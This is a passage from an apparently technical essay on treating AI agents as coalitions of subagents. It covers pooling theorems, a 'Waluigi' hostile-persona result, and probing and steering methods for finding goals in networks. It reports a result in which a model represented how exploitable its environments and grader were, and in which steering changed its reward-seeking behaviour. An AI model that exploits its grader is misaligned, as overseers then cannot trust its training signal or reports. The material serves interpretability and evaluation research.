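Even a test with low error rates shows only that an agent behaves like a known coalition. Lee and colleagues, whose theory appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, ask what a coalition inside a network would have to look like for its members to benefit. Each subagent is a probability distribution $P_i$ over outcomes, and its welfare is the average of its own log-probability. If P is the distribution of the whole agent, member i gains

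$$\Delta_i=\mathbb{E}_P[\log P_i]-\mathbb{E}_{P_i}[\log P_i]$$

compared with deciding alone. They chose log-probability because language models train on it.

Under turn-taking, which corresponds to linear pooling, the members can't all gain. With weights $\beta_i$, the gains satisfy

$$\sum_i\beta_i\Delta_i=-\sum_{i,j}\beta_i\beta_j\,\mathrm{KL}(P_j\,\|\,P_i)$$

where KL measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. If the members differ, the weighted sum is below zero, so at least one of them loses.

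Logarithmic pooling can benefit both members. Suppose the price subagent alone would pick the cheap, middle and low-emission suppliers with probabilities of 20%, 79.9% and 0.1%, and the emissions subagent alone would pick them with probabilities of 0.1%, 79.9% and 20%. With equal weights, the pool picks the middle supplier 97% of the time, and each member's welfare rises from −0.51 to −0.36. Both gain because they like the middle supplier and each nearly rules out the other's second choice. More partisan members can do worse. If the price subagent's probabilities are 70%, 28% and 2%, as in the earlier compromise example, its welfare falls from −0.68 to −1.39.

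Lee and colleagues prove that a subagent can gain from joining a coalition while one of its own smaller subagents loses. Whether the coalition benefits its members can therefore depend on how finely a theorist divides it into subagents.

Their best-known application is to personas. Some users have reported that training a model to be helpful makes it easier to bring out a hostile opposite, nicknamed "Waluigi" after the rival of the video-game character Luigi. In the theory, let $v_i$ be the log-probabilities of persona i minus their average under P. A small change in the weights then changes the whole agent's log-probabilities by about

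$$\Delta L\approx\sum_i\Delta\beta_i\,v_i$$

If Luigi's weight rises by δ but the agent's overall behaviour has to stay nearly the same, something must cancel the term $\delta v_{\text{Luigi}}$, and a persona whose overlap with Luigi is negative can do this by gaining weight. Suppose δ is 0.1, $v_{\text{Luigi}}$ has length 1, the total change may be at most 0.04, and Waluigi's overlap with Luigi is −0.5. Waluigi's weight then has to rise by at least (0.1 − 0.04)/0.5 = 0.12.

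That figure assumes that any lost weight comes from personas unrelated to Luigi. Lee and colleagues describe the case with a single Waluigi as one where no other persona loses weight, which is impossible because the weights must add up to one. Their general inequality avoids this problem by letting personas similar to Luigi lose weight instead, in which case Waluigi needs to gain less weight, or none. The effect also disappears if training is allowed to change the agent's behaviour enough.

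They also prove that, for the same small overall change, bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone. Like their other results, both theorems describe the probability model, not any particular trained network.

### From a fitted component to a mechanism

Looking inside an agent can settle questions that its choices leave open. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She could be running either of two programs. One estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls if she will probably win, which means she wants money. The other estimates them from Bob's confident manner and calls if she will probably lose, which means she wants to flatter him. Both programs call here, so her choice doesn't show which goal she has, but the code does if its variables mean what their names suggest.

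A neural network has no named variable that stores its goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reports training up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then training a classifier to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifier failed, and the paper concludes that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. This is a good reason to be cautious about reading goals from raw weights. It is weaker evidence about whether goals can be found in a single network's activity, because rearranging a network's hidden units changes its weights without changing what it does.

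Researchers usually examine that activity in two ways. If h is the list of activity values at some layer and w is a direction, a probe reads $w^\top h$. In steering, researchers add a multiple of w to h and observe what changes. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) measures the two separately in three model families, because the best direction for reading a concept need not be the best for changing it.

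Højmark and colleagues cite a steering result from Anthropic that bears more directly on goals. Claude Fable 5 had different internal representations for environments that were easier or harder to exploit, and steering against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This suggests that the representation influenced its behaviour. However, a model can represent a grader without having the goal of pleasing it, and clumsy steering can lower reward by damaging the model's skills, so the result needs to be compared with the effect of steering in random directions at equal strength.

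For the purchasing agent, the evaluator could first fit two components to its choices and then look for a direction that separates price-led from emissions-led runs. Steering the agent along this direction while it writes its plan should change the supplier, and also the shipping route and packaging, which the evaluator did not use to find the direction. The agent should still report prices and emissions correctly.

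A unified agent could also pass that test, because steering might make it care more about emissions. Price cuts can distinguish the two cases. The price subagent described earlier values a tonne at €200 and switches once the low-emission supplier cuts its price by €7,000. If steering gives the emissions subagent control more often, the share of orders going to the cheap supplier at smaller cuts should fall, perhaps from 60% to 30%, but the price subagent should still switch at €7,000. If the agent is unified and its exchange rate varies between runs, steering should change the price difference at which it switches. Raising its average rate from €455 to €600 per tonne would make it favor the low-emission supplier at a premium of up to €15,000, instead of about €11,400.

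Removing the emissions component should make the agent choose the cheap supplier at every cut below €7,000. It should still switch at €7,000, because the price subagent's own exchange rate hasn't changed. If this prediction and the earlier one held on new orders, and random directions had no such effect, the fitted components would correspond to parts of the mechanism that makes the choice. The evaluator should try this first on a model trained to have two goals without a prompt naming them, since in the prompted switcher the direction might only reflect the wording of the instruction.
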